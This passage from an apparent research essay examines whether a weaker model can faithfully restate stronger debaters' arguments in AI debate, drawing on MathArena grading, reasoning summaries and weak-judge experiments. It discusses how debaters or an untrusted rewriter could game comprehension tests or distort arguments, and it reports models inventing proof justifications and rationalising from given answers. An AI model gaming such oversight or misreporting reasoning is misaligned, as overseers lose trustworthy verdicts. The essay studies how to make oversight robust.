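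A repair loop has the same difficulty. A weak rewriter can compare figures, names and symbols with the original, as ordinary software can to some extent. But to notice that it has misunderstood an argument, the rewriter would need the understanding it lacked the first time. A stronger model could find more of the damage, but an untrusted one could also invent discrepancies to favour one side. The final decision in Pseudo-Formalization was valuable because a model went back to the original text. In a debate, that model would read all the rhetoric, so it would have to resist persuasion as well as follow the argument. If overseers had a model that could do both, they could simply make it the judge.

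Training looks more promising for a small rewriter. After training on translation, ProofBridge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, kept changed numbers at least five times as often as the model it came from, and far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mathematical ability and faithfulness to a text are partly separate skills, so a weaker trusted model could be more faithful than a stronger one. But ProofBridge still restored the original number in more than half of the cases that could be classified, and it usually filled in deleted reasoning.

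The training signal matters as much as the size of the model. Rewarding a matching final answer is too weak a signal, and asking a strong model to grade faithfulness means trusting its grades. Gui and colleagues propose training on proofs with small deliberate edits. Overseers could likewise change a number or reverse an inequality in a debate argument, then reward the rewriter for keeping the change. They would know exactly what should survive, so they wouldn't need a strong model to grade the result for edits this simple. Such tests are much harder to create for a condition like the one about what the doctors knew, because someone first has to recognise that the argument depends on it.

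## Rewriting in working systems

Models already restate each other's reasoning in systems that people use. MathArena, a public platform where researchers at ETH Zurich and Sofia University's INSAIT institute test models on mathematics, has one model rewrite olympiad proofs before other models grade them. Companies that sell reasoning models show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text.

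### MathArena's uniform style

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the MathArena team graded models' solutions to the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof contest for the country's best high-school students. GPT-5.4's proofs were clear and well organised, GLM 5's had long paragraphs that were hard to follow, and Qwen3.5-397B's often omitted important details. Model judges have well-documented biases, so the team had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rewrite every proof in one concise, formal style before grading.

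The team's instructions cover most of the ways a rewrite could alter a proof. Gemini had to remove repetition but keep every claim and computation, with exactly as much justification as in the original. It could not correct mistakes or finish an incomplete proof. If the original switched approaches partway through, with a remark such as "Wait, this step doesn't work", Gemini had to keep the switch but word it more formally. A similar rule would be useful in debate, because the paraphrases in von Recum and colleagues' experiment lost much of the doubt expressed in the originals.

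The team also warned Gemini not to invent content when a proof was mostly empty, noting that models sometimes do this. In a debate, a rewriter that invents arguments could help a debater who had no defence for its answer.

Two of the instructions are in tension. Gemini had to make the rewrite as concise as possible, with no unnecessary explanation, but keep all the reasoning. It could do both only by correctly identifying which explanations were necessary. A weaker model might cut a necessary one, such as the clause about what the doctors knew in the kidney-stone argument.

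### Grades after rewriting

The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini itself. Each scored the rewritten proofs from 0 to 7 against a rubric and could run code to check calculations. If the three scores for a proof weren't close, each judge read the others' assessments and scored it again. The lowest of the final scores counted. Members of the team then reviewed every solution.

The table gives the share of available points that three models' proofs received.

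| Proofs written by | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The human review changed the scores very little. MathArena runs each model four times, so a model could earn at most 168 points. The review added one point each to Gemini's and Claude's totals and left GPT-5.4's the same.

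GPT-5.4's proofs scored 95.2% after a rewrite by a model whose own proofs scored 74.4%. The rewrite lost at most 8 of the 168 possible points. This is good evidence that a model can restate difficult, correct arguments written by a somewhat stronger one.

The result may overstate the rewriter's ability, though. Gemini could solve most of the problems itself, so few of the proofs can have been far beyond it. The judges also had rubrics based on reference solutions, which a debate judge would not have. They therefore knew which steps to look for and may have recognised a step even if the rewrite had damaged it.

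Errors in the proofs seem to have survived rewriting. As a judge, Gemini gave Claude's proofs 66.1%, far above the 47.0% they received after human review. GPT-5.4 graded the same rewrites and matched the human-reviewed score. The rewrites therefore still contained enough of the errors for a better judge to find, although Gemini had missed or not penalized many of them. A model can apparently pass on a mistake it doesn't detect, at least in a proof, where it can copy most of the formulas.

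This is more encouraging than Gui and colleagues' Lean experiment, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only about 5% of deliberately changed numbers. MathArena's rewrites didn't have to compile, and the instructions prohibited corrections, which may explain much of the difference. But the MathArena team didn't plant errors and count how many survived, so Gemini may have corrected errors in the originals without anyone noticing.

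Another MathArena test suggests that the ban on corrections was necessary. The team altered true statements from research abstracts to make them false, then asked models to prove them. Gemini scored 16.2% because it usually claimed to have proved the false statement. Some models added an assumption that made the statement true and described it as standard. When the team let models criticise and revise their proofs, they failed most often by trying to repair the proof instead of rejecting the statement.

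### How the team checked the rewrites

The team checked the rewrites by hand and found that Gemini followed the instructions reliably. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives no error rate, so a small amount of garbling is possible.

The human review of the grades is a limited check on the rewriting. Reviewers could read the judges' explanations, and they assumed that the judges had found every relevant issue in the two geometry problems, where many solutions contained pages of algebra. The reviewers' remarks about style suggest that they saw the original proofs, but *Beyond Benchmarks* does not specify which version they graded. If they used the rewrites, a garbled step could have misled them as well as the judges.

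The team also never ran the jury on the original proofs, which GPT-5.4 might have graded just as well. The accurate grades therefore show that rewriting is compatible with good judging, but not that it improved the judging.

The rubrics caused more trouble than the rewrites. Gemini drafted them from reference solutions, and some were too rigid to allow minor variations on a valid approach. The team substantially revised most of them, but small wording problems still misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human grades. The judges would probably be just as sensitive to a small mistake in a rewritten argument.

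Gemini was less successful at a harder kind of restatement, translating claims from recent papers into Lean for a test of research-level proofs. Its translations weren't good enough, so the team gave the job to GPT-5.4 and told it to drop any claim that looked difficult to translate faithfully. Both models then checked each translation for weakened or distorted claims, and people reviewed the translations that passed.

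Benchmark designers can replace a difficult claim with another. But if a debate rewriter declined to restate a difficult argument, the judge would have either nothing to read from that side or the original argument, rhetoric included.

### Who writes the summaries in commercial products

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer customers summaries of their models' reasoning. Anthropic is the clearest about where they come from. *Thinking*, part of its developer documentation, says that the summary comes from a different model from the one the customer is using, and that no setting returns the original reasoning. Anthropic says the summary preserves the "key ideas", but doesn't name the summarising model or give an error rate. *Extended thinking*, an earlier version of the documentation, describes the same arrangement for Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

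OpenAI has named the summariser for at least one product. According to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), o3-mini, with custom instructions, summarised the reasoning of a research tool built on an early version of the larger o3. As in debate with a weak rewriter, a smaller model restated a stronger model's reasoning. OpenAI tested the summariser for disallowed content and safety, and its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives the summariser for those models a safety score of 0.95. A summary could pass such tests and still misstate the reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, describes summaries at different levels of detail but doesn't identify the model that writes them or make any claim about their accuracy.

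Google's *Gemini thinking* describes Gemini's summaries as "summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts" but doesn't specify what writes them. It advises developers to study the summaries when an answer disappoints them, to see how the model reached its conclusion. That advice is useful only if the summaries are reasonably accurate, and the document gives no measure of their accuracy.

These summaries serve purposes that a debate rewriter doesn't have. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) reports that when OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning in February 2025, it added a step that removes unsafe content and "simplifies any complex ideas". A company representative told eWeek that the original reasoning stays hidden because it is hard to understand (*OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*).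 Simplification is reasonable for curious customers, but in a debate it could remove the condition that makes a correct argument work.

### Faults in the summaries

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' reasoning contained more detail than the companies' summaries of it.

Sometimes there is no summary. According to one reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, this is known and expected behaviour for some requests to o3, especially those that let the model use tools. The reply adds that OpenAI has improved the summaries for its GPT-5 models. But *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports missing summaries for 138 responses at low reasoning effort and 101 at high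 effort. Overseers of a debate could easily notice a missing summary and run the rewriter again, but they might never notice that a fluent summary had left out the decisive step.

Some researchers don't trust the summaries enough to use them as evidence. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) studies 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It evaluates only the model's final assessments because each summary is at most a "compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of the reasoning.

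The GPT-5.5 study uses summaries of the model's reasoning to measure behaviour such as caution and the checking of references. It gives a missing summary the lowest score on every measure, but warns that the behaviour may still have occurred in the hidden reasoning. Similarly, when a summary contains no expression of doubt, the model may have had none, or the summariser may have cut it.

### Why a restatement can do better

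OpenAI says the reasoning behind a response can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, so a readable summary often has to omit most of it. A step may be missing from the summary only because the summariser had to keep it short.

Human experts also leave out conditions when they summarise. The MathArena team found that the abstracts of mathematics papers often omit assumptions that the result needs, and had Gemini restore them from the full text. The mathematicians presumably understood their own theorems, so conditions can be lost even without a capability gap.

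A debate rewriter can keep every condition and use more words than the debater did, so it would probably omit less than commercial summaries do. The invented or altered claims in those summaries are more worrying for debate, because a lack of space doesn't explain them.

Commercial summaries also get less scrutiny than a rewriter would need. A debate's verdict would depend on the rewriter's restatement, but in Anthropic's system the reasoning model never receives the summary, so a mistake in it can't affect the answer. Mistakes in InftyThink+'s summaries can, because the model has to continue from them. Customers can't compare a commercial summary with the original, and a company could run a poor summariser for a long time without seeing its models' answers get worse.

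The products show that one model can restate another's reasoning routinely and quickly. Anthropic's summaries appear while the reasoning model is still working. But the companies don't publish error rates for summarisers of different strengths, so their products provide no estimate of how quickly errors increase with the capability gap.

Researchers could measure this with MathArena's proofs, which already have human grades. They could have progressively weaker models rewrite the proofs under the same instructions, then have GPT-5.4 grade every version. If correct proofs lost points as the rewriter got weaker, the loss would estimate the harm from garbling. If flawed proofs gained points, the rewriter would probably be repairing or hiding their errors.

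## How well weak models follow the reasoning of stronger ones

A rewriter has to decide which parts of an argument the conclusion depends on, and if it can't follow the argument, it has to guess. Several recent experiments measure how well weak models follow stronger ones by having the weak models finish a stronger model's reasoning, look for errors in it, or judge a debate.

### Finishing a stronger model's reasoning

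In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 written reasoning traces from 12 models on competition mathematics (MATH), logic puzzles from law-school admission tests (LSAT) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They cut the correct traces after every third sentence. For each cut, a small model read everything before it, continued the reasoning and gave an answer. The small models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion.

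If a trace shows its steps clearly, a small model should be able to take over early. Transfer utility measures this:

TU = (1/|X|) × Σ μ(x), summed over every x in X

X is the set of points 2%, 4%, and so on up to 100% of the way through a trace. μ(x) is the small models' accuracy after reading the first x% of a trace, averaged over traces and then over the small models. For example, a trace scores about 0.5 if a small model gets the problem wrong until it has read half the trace and right from then on, and about 0.1 if the answer becomes clear only in the last tenth. The score includes problems that the small model could have solved alone, so it is better for comparing strong models than for measuring how much a weak one understands.

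These are the results for five of the models on MATH.

| Model | Accuracy | Average trace length (tokens) | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 2,377 | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 54.9% |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 34.2% |

Accuracy and transfer utility were weakly negatively correlated (−0.35) across all the models and subjects, so the traces of more accurate models tended to be slightly less useful to small ones. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model overall but ranked near the bottom on transfer utility. Kimi-K2 was among the best on both measures, though, so a strong model's reasoning doesn't have to be hard to follow.

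Length matters more. Its correlation with transfer utility was +0.68, probably because short traces skip steps that only a strong reader can fill in. Word limits on debaters, such as those Kenton and colleagues used, could therefore make arguments harder to rewrite. The ranking of models stayed similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so other factors matter too. More text could also confuse the small models. On the LSAT, 6% to 14% of the added three-sentence pieces, depending on which model wrote the trace, turned a right answer into a wrong one even though the trace was correct.

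Ordinary training may do little to improve this. Roytburg and colleagues scored the traces with three reward models, which rate responses for use in training. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the ratings were almost uncorrelated with transfer utility. However, a debater writes for a reader, so its arguments may be easier to follow than these traces. The small models are also far weaker than any rewriter overseers would probably choose.

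### Weak models as checkers

Roytburg and colleagues also had small models label the reasoning in whole traces as correct or incorrect. Some of the incorrect traces contained a model's own mistakes on problems that most of the 12 models had failed. To make the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

They scored the checkers on precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are wrong, so a checker with low precision is rejecting correct reasoning. Recall is the share of wrong traces that the checker flags. The table shows how each measure correlated with transfer utility when Phi-3-Mini did the checking.

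| Subject and type of error | Precision | Precision, adjusted for length | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, inserted | +0.90 | +0.84 | +0.62 |
| MATH, natural | +0.87 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| LSAT, inserted | +0.82 | +0.73 | −0.32 |
| LSAT, natural | +0.66 | +0.45 | +0.59 |
| GPQA, inserted | +0.77 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| GPQA, natural | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.69 |

On MATH, Phi-3-Mini was better at checking traces that small models could also use to finish the problem. With natural errors, 90% of the Kimi-K2 traces it flagged were wrong, compared with 72% for GPT-OSS-120B. It caught 73% of Kimi-K2's wrong traces and 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The two sets of errors came from different problems, which may explain some of the difference.

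The LSAT results with inserted errors show more clearly that a weak model can mistake correct reasoning for an error. Phi-3-Mini's precision ranged from 93% on DeepSeek-R1's traces to 13% on Qwen3-8B's, so about seven in eight of the Qwen3-8B traces it flagged were correct. Higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but didn't help Phi-3-Mini find more of the errors. A rewriter that mistakes sound reasoning for an error may try to fix it or leave it out.

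Transfer utility was no longer a useful guide on GPQA, where none of its correlations with precision or recall held up after adjusting for length. Phi-3-Mini caught at most 35% of any model's wrong traces and none of Kimi-K2's natural errors, even though Kimi-K2's traces were among the most useful for finishing the problems. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. A small model can often recheck algebra using only the written steps, but it can't recognize a wrong physical constant if it doesn't know the right one.

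The same small model can therefore use a scientific argument without being able to tell whether it is sound. This matters less for a rewriter than for a judge, because a rewriter can copy a constant without being able to check it. But a rewriter that lacks the relevant knowledge may drop an important condition, such as "at room temperature" for a formula that fails at high temperatures.

### Checking the answer instead of the argument

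A model can also seem to follow an argument when it is only checking the conclusion. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for errors in 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions a model flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. When the models weren't shown the correct answer, Qwen3-32B scored 53% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 84%.

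Telling the models the correct answer almost closed this gap for solutions with a wrong final answer. Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of them and Fable 5 flagged 99%. Another 24 solutions had the correct answer but an error in the reasoning. Knowing the answer didn't help the models find those errors, though the sample is small and few of the errors were essential to the conclusion.

Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the models solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. The models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of them when it was given no answer, but only 19% when it was told the wrong answer was correct. When the models were told that a sound solution had the wrong answer, they flagged it far more often, and in 83% of the additional flags they blamed a particular step in the reasoning.

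A rewriter could likewise produce a plausible account of an argument by working backwards from the conclusion, and asking it to explain the argument might not expose this.

Other evidence is more favourable to weak readers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. In balanced accuracy, the smaller models trailed the strongest by at most about 10 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B averaged 77% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88%. The difference from the physics results may be partly because olympiad proofs depend less on outside facts and partly because Qwen3.5-35B is newer than Qwen3-32B.

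The smaller models were up to 25 percentage points less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. They also accepted flawed proofs more often. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B made up a justification that was missing from a proof and then accepted the proof.

Naik and colleagues found that better instructions removed much of the difference. One set told the model to repair the proof first, then reject it if the repairs were substantial. Combining 12 verdicts from eight sets of instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 76% to 85% on one collection of proofs. Overseers could adapt the repair instruction for a rewriter by having it list everything it would need to add to make the argument work, then leave those additions out of its restatement.

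### When a weak judge can use a stronger critic

Debate gives a weak reader more help, because another strong model can point to the step that matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and on logic puzzles with coloured grids. One strong model, the proposer, gave an answer. A second instance of the same model, the critic, chose whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic.

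The gains below are in macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights right and wrong answers equally. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
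| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain was 7.3 points, so the three successful pairings gained roughly 7 to 16 points. The other two changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

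Elasky and colleagues think debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The three successful pairings met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the experiment can't show how much each condition matters. Claude Opus also labelled the last two columns, and no human checked how reliable its labels were.

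In one successful debate, a program had to build a tree with n points and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The program rejected totals below n, but the critic showed that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge rederived this minimum, then tested a tree with three points and a total of 3, which the program wrongly accepted. The same judge had approved the program without the critic. A rewriter would only have needed to preserve "2n − 1", but changing it to "about 2n" could have made the judge's check fail.

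In one failed debate, a critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when n = 0. The gpt-oss-20B judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special rule for that case, and approved the program with 99% confidence. It made this mistake even though its instructions told it to trace the code independently, so telling a rewriter to make sure it understands an argument may achieve little.

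A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds three pairings on mathematics. It reports that debate beat consultancy in two of them, bringing the total to five of eight pairings. These are the macro-F1 scores, including those of a judge that read only the proposer's original solution.

| Debaters / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
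| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The comparison with consultancy makes debate look better than it was. The gpt-oss judge did just as well with only the solution as with a debate about it, and the weakest judge did better with only the solution. More argument from a strong model can evidently make a weak judge's verdicts worse.

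The update also raises doubts about how much the successful judges were checking. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would explain part of the gap, but the update still concludes that the judges were probably just accepting the critic's view much of the time. The setup was also cooperative, since the critic could agree and both debaters could win. A commenter on the update described the setup as a grader with extra help rather than adversarial debate.

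The logic puzzles are the most encouraging result for rewriting. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of them alone and Opus 4.5 only 29%, yet both judged answers about as accurately as their stronger critics did. This means some weaker models can use arguments they couldn't have produced. But a weak rewriter can also lose the most content when the critic knows much more than the judge.

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals after the critic's first statement. If that holds in adversarial debates, overseers could drop the rebuttals, which would leave the rewriter less text to get wrong.

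### Testing the rewriter first

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that the critic outperforms the judge on a small set of questions with known answers before using debate. Overseers could similarly test a rewriter on each argument by asking it questions that it could answer correctly only if it had followed the argument. If it failed, the judge would receive the original with a label explaining why it wasn't rewritten.

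The questions have to depend on the reasoning. For the kidney-stone argument, "Which treatment does the debater favour?" tests only whether the rewriter has read the conclusion, and "How many patients with large stones received B?" tests only copying. These would be better:

- If 80% of the patients on each treatment had small stones, what would the two overall success rates be? (About 89% for A and 83% for B.)
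- If the table grouped patients by their blood pressure a week after treatment, would better results in both groups still show that A is better? (Not necessarily, because the treatment could have changed their blood pressure.)
- If doctors had given both treatments the same mix of stones, would the debater's explanation for A's lower total still work? (No.)

Similar questions appear in advice for human readers. *How to read Mathematics?* (2026), a study guide, suggests asking where a proof uses each assumption and working through the proof with a concrete example. An example with new numbers is especially useful for a rewriter, because the rewriter can't find the answer in the text.

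The rewriter might already know the answers from its training. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) measures how much readers learn from science news by asking them the same questions before and after reading. Overseers could do the same with the rewriter and ignore the questions it answered correctly before it saw the argument. Prior knowledge can be harmful when the rewriter knows a familiar version of the argument, because it may answer from that version and then substitute it for the one it was given.

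Ten yes-or-no questions would be enough to catch pure guessing. With a pass mark of eight, a rewriter that guesses passes about 5% of the time, while one with a 95% chance of getting each question right passes about 99% of the time. Partial understanding is harder to detect. A rewriter that follows nine steps out of ten could pass with a score of nine and then drop the tenth step, which would destroy the argument. It would be safer to divide the argument into modules, as in Pseudo-Formalization, and require a pass on each one.

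Someone also has to write the questions, and none of the participants in the debate is a good choice. A rewriter can't write good questions about an argument it doesn't follow. The debater who wrote the argument could make the questions impossible, so that the rewriter failed and the debater's own rhetoric reached the judge. The opponent could make them too easy, so that the rewriter passed and then garbled the argument. Overseers could have both debaters answer each proposed question separately and keep only the questions on which their answers agree, though either debater could block a question by deliberately giving a different answer.

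Questions with a calculable answer are the safest, because software can mark them. Asking for the weakest step would be much less reliable. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, the physicists and a separate review by AI models often both found an error in a solution, but they agreed on the first false step only 51% of the time.

The rewriter could also answer each question several times. If its answers change, it probably hasn't understood the argument. Overseers can use this check without knowing the right answer, but they would miss a rewriter that misreads the argument the same way every time.

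Passing the test wouldn't guarantee a faithful rewrite, since even a capable model may correct what it should copy, as happened in Gui and colleagues' experiment. Overseers would still need to check that the finished text is faithful.

### When the rewriter fails

Suppose the rewriter can follow 70 out of 100 difficult correct arguments and garbles the other 30. Suppose also that a test catches 24 of those 30 and wrongly fails 7 of the 70. The 31 arguments that fail would go to the judge unchanged, and the rewriter would restate the other 69, including 6 it hadn't followed. The judge would receive 94 arguments intact instead of 70, well above the roughly 84% needed to break even in the illustrative model.

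The drawback is that 31 arguments keep their original style, and they are mostly the hardest ones. The judge is probably least able to check these, and so most likely to be swayed by confidence or formatting. A reminder on the label to ignore style would probably help only partly, as Hwang and colleagues' warnings did. The judge might also take the label as a sign that the argument is profound or confused. Overseers could reduce this risk by measuring how often labelled arguments are right on questions with known answers and telling the judge the result.

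Restoring the style on only one side could do more harm than leaving it on both. The earlier judge follows the more forceful debater in two debates out of seven and decides the rest on content, where it is right 85% of the time. If only one argument goes through unchanged, it will usually be the more forceful one. When that argument is correct, the judge is right in 5/7 × 0.85 + 2/7 = 89% of debates. When it is wrong, the judge is right in only 5/7 × 0.85 = 61%.

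Showing the judge both originals whenever either one fails would remove that imbalance. The judge would be right 75% of the time, the same as without a rewriter. But a debater could still bring rhetoric back by writing obscurely, and an opponent who had written plainly, expecting a rewrite, would be at a disadvantage.

The overseers could keep most of the text neutral by passing through the original wording of only the modules that the rewriter fails. They could also show the debater which questions the rewriter got wrong and let the debater try once more. An honest debater could then add a missing step or define a term. This would train debaters to write for a weaker reader, as prover-verifier games do, and might similarly reduce accuracy somewhat. The overseers should not reduce the reward of a debater that fails again, because that would train debaters to avoid correct answers that are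 hard to explain.

Despite these drawbacks, giving the judge an argument in its original wording is usually better than letting the rewriter garble it, because losing only the correct argument cuts the judge's accuracy to 20% in the illustrative model. As the capability gap grows, the rewriter would fail more often, until most of the debate reached the judge unchanged. The rewriter would then be of little use, but the overseers could see this from its failure rate.

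## Whether difficult correct arguments lose more than simple wrong ones

Rewriting puts the correct side at a disadvantage only if rewriters damage difficult arguments more than simple ones and the correct side has the difficult argument more often than the wrong side does. Both are true of the kidney-stone debate, but either can be true without the other.

Suppose a rewriter garbles a difficult argument with probability g and a simple one with probability s, regardless of which side is correct. If a share c of correct arguments and a share w of wrong ones are difficult, the rewriter garbles correct arguments with probability cg + (1 − c)s and wrong ones with probability wg + (1 − w)s. The difference is

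(c − w)(g − s)

With g = 30%, s = 5%, c = 60% and w = 40%, the rewriter garbles 20% of correct arguments and 15% of wrong ones, a penalty of 5 percentage points for correct arguments. If wrong arguments were difficult more often than correct ones, the same rewriter would garble a larger share of the wrong arguments.

Rewriting could still reduce accuracy if the difference were zero, because in the illustrative survival model, losing a correct argument lowers accuracy more than losing a wrong one raises it. The formula also assumes that garbling an argument always hurts the side making it, but the models in Gui and colleagues' Lean experiment often repaired errors, which would help a wrong argument.

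Rewriters plausibly damage difficult arguments more than simple ones, although no experiment has measured this in debates. It is much less clear whether correct arguments tend to be the difficult ones.

### When the correct argument is the simple one

A short counterexample can refute an elaborate wrong argument. Suppose one debater claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The debater could list the results for n = 0 to 39, all of which are prime, and add several paragraphs of number theory that contain a mistake. The opponent can answer in one line by pointing out that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Even a weak rewriter can copy that line, though one wrong digit would make the counterexample wrong.

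The truth can also be surprising without being complicated. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* concern little-known developments in science and technology. In one, a judge may start out believing that supersonic aircraft never existed. The debater on the correct side mainly has to report facts, which a rewriter can restate without following a long chain of reasoning.

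However, overseers will mostly use debate for questions that the judge can't settle alone. If a simple argument led to the right answer, the judge might not have needed a debate. The remaining questions may include more cases like the kidney stones, where the obvious comparison gives the wrong answer. This is a reason to expect correct arguments to be difficult more often, but nobody appears to have counted how often they are.

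At first sight, research on models' written reasoning suggests that wrong arguments may not be the simpler ones. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than correct ones on three sets of math problems. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) finds the same pattern and gives a likely reason. Most failures began early, and the models then kept building on the mistake with steps that each looked plausible.

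The link between answer length and accuracy varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts models' answers to MATH problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in the third and fourth groups but only 44.4% of the time in the longest group. The link was much weaker for QwQ-32B and Qwen3, which write long answers anyway.

These results are weak evidence about debates. Models reason longer and make more mistakes on harder problems, so wrong answers can have longer reasoning on average even if the wrong argument is no longer than the correct one on any given problem. Models also write this reasoning for themselves, with false starts that a debater would leave out. And length is only a rough measure of how hard an argument is to rewrite, since many familiar steps may be easier to restate than one new idea.

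A debater can write a substantial case for a side that contradicts its prior beliefs. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), GPT-5-chat compared arguments that agreed with a model's prior beliefs with arguments that went against them. It rated the latter as clearer and more relevant, and they tended to contain more evidence and examples. The debates were about subjective questions, so these arguments were not defending wrong answers, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a strong debater on the wrong side will offer only a bare comparison of totals.

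### Proofs that look better than they are

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 model-written proofs for 145 problems from six competitions on a scale from 0 to 7. OpenAI's o3 then graded the same proofs under several conditions, including with both a reference solution and a marking scheme, and with neither.

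Without that help, o3 scored weak proofs (those with scores of 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points higher and strong proofs (those with scores of 5 to 7) 0.8 points lower. The average difference between a strong proof and a weak one therefore shrank by 2.5 points. These figures compare o3's scores with and without the help, so they don't measure its error against the experts' scores.

This supports the worry about rewriting, because a rewriter has no reference solution either and may also have trouble telling how much of the problem an argument has solved. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped problems by how well o3 itself did on them. On problems where o3's own proofs scored 2 or less, the unaided grader gave 1.4 points more than the aided one. On problems where they scored at least 5, it gave 0.9 points less. Problems that o3 can't solve probably also have more weak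 proofs, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the grader's ability from that of the proofs' quality.

Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 cases in which the aided and unaided graders differed most, by at least 4 points, and found that 80% involved proofs that had fundamental errors but were presented in a sophisticated way. On a 2022 Putnam problem, the unaided grader rated a proof essentially correct and gave it 7. The aided grader gave it 1 because an inequality failed for some values.

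So the wrong arguments that misled o3 most were not simple ones. If their advantage came from presentation, a rewriter could remove it, and rewriting would hurt the wrong side more than the correct side.

How much sophistication a rewriter could remove depends on whether it is in the style or the content. Ma and colleagues' best grader, even with a reference solution, gave too much credit to a geometry-like construction by Gemini that used an elaborate "height function" but never checked that certain paths don't cross. A faithful rewriter would have to keep the height function, because it is the argument. The rewrite might make the missing check easier to see, but a rewriter that didn't understand the construction could also fill the gap with a reassuring phrase.

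An experiment on school mathematics suggests that changing an answer's style may fix few grading errors. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers from real high-school exams for *RealMath-Eval*. They took 72 answers that a model had graded at least two points away from the expert's score and had each one rewritten in a standard format with its logic unchanged. The model's grade was still at least two points off for 64 of them. Some of the eight improvements may be due to chance, since Mao and colleagues had picked answers with unusually inaccurate grades.

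These answers were mostly rough, though, so the experiment tested the effect of tidying rough work and provides less evidence about removing polish from a wrong proof. Mao and colleagues also measured how predictable the students' mistaken steps were to a small language model. Rewriting made the steps less predictable, which fits the idea that unfamiliar reasoning stays unfamiliar in a neutral style.

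### Refuted statements and invented proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model judges on university-level proofs. Five models, including one of the judges, attempted 272 problems, and human experts scored their proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass.

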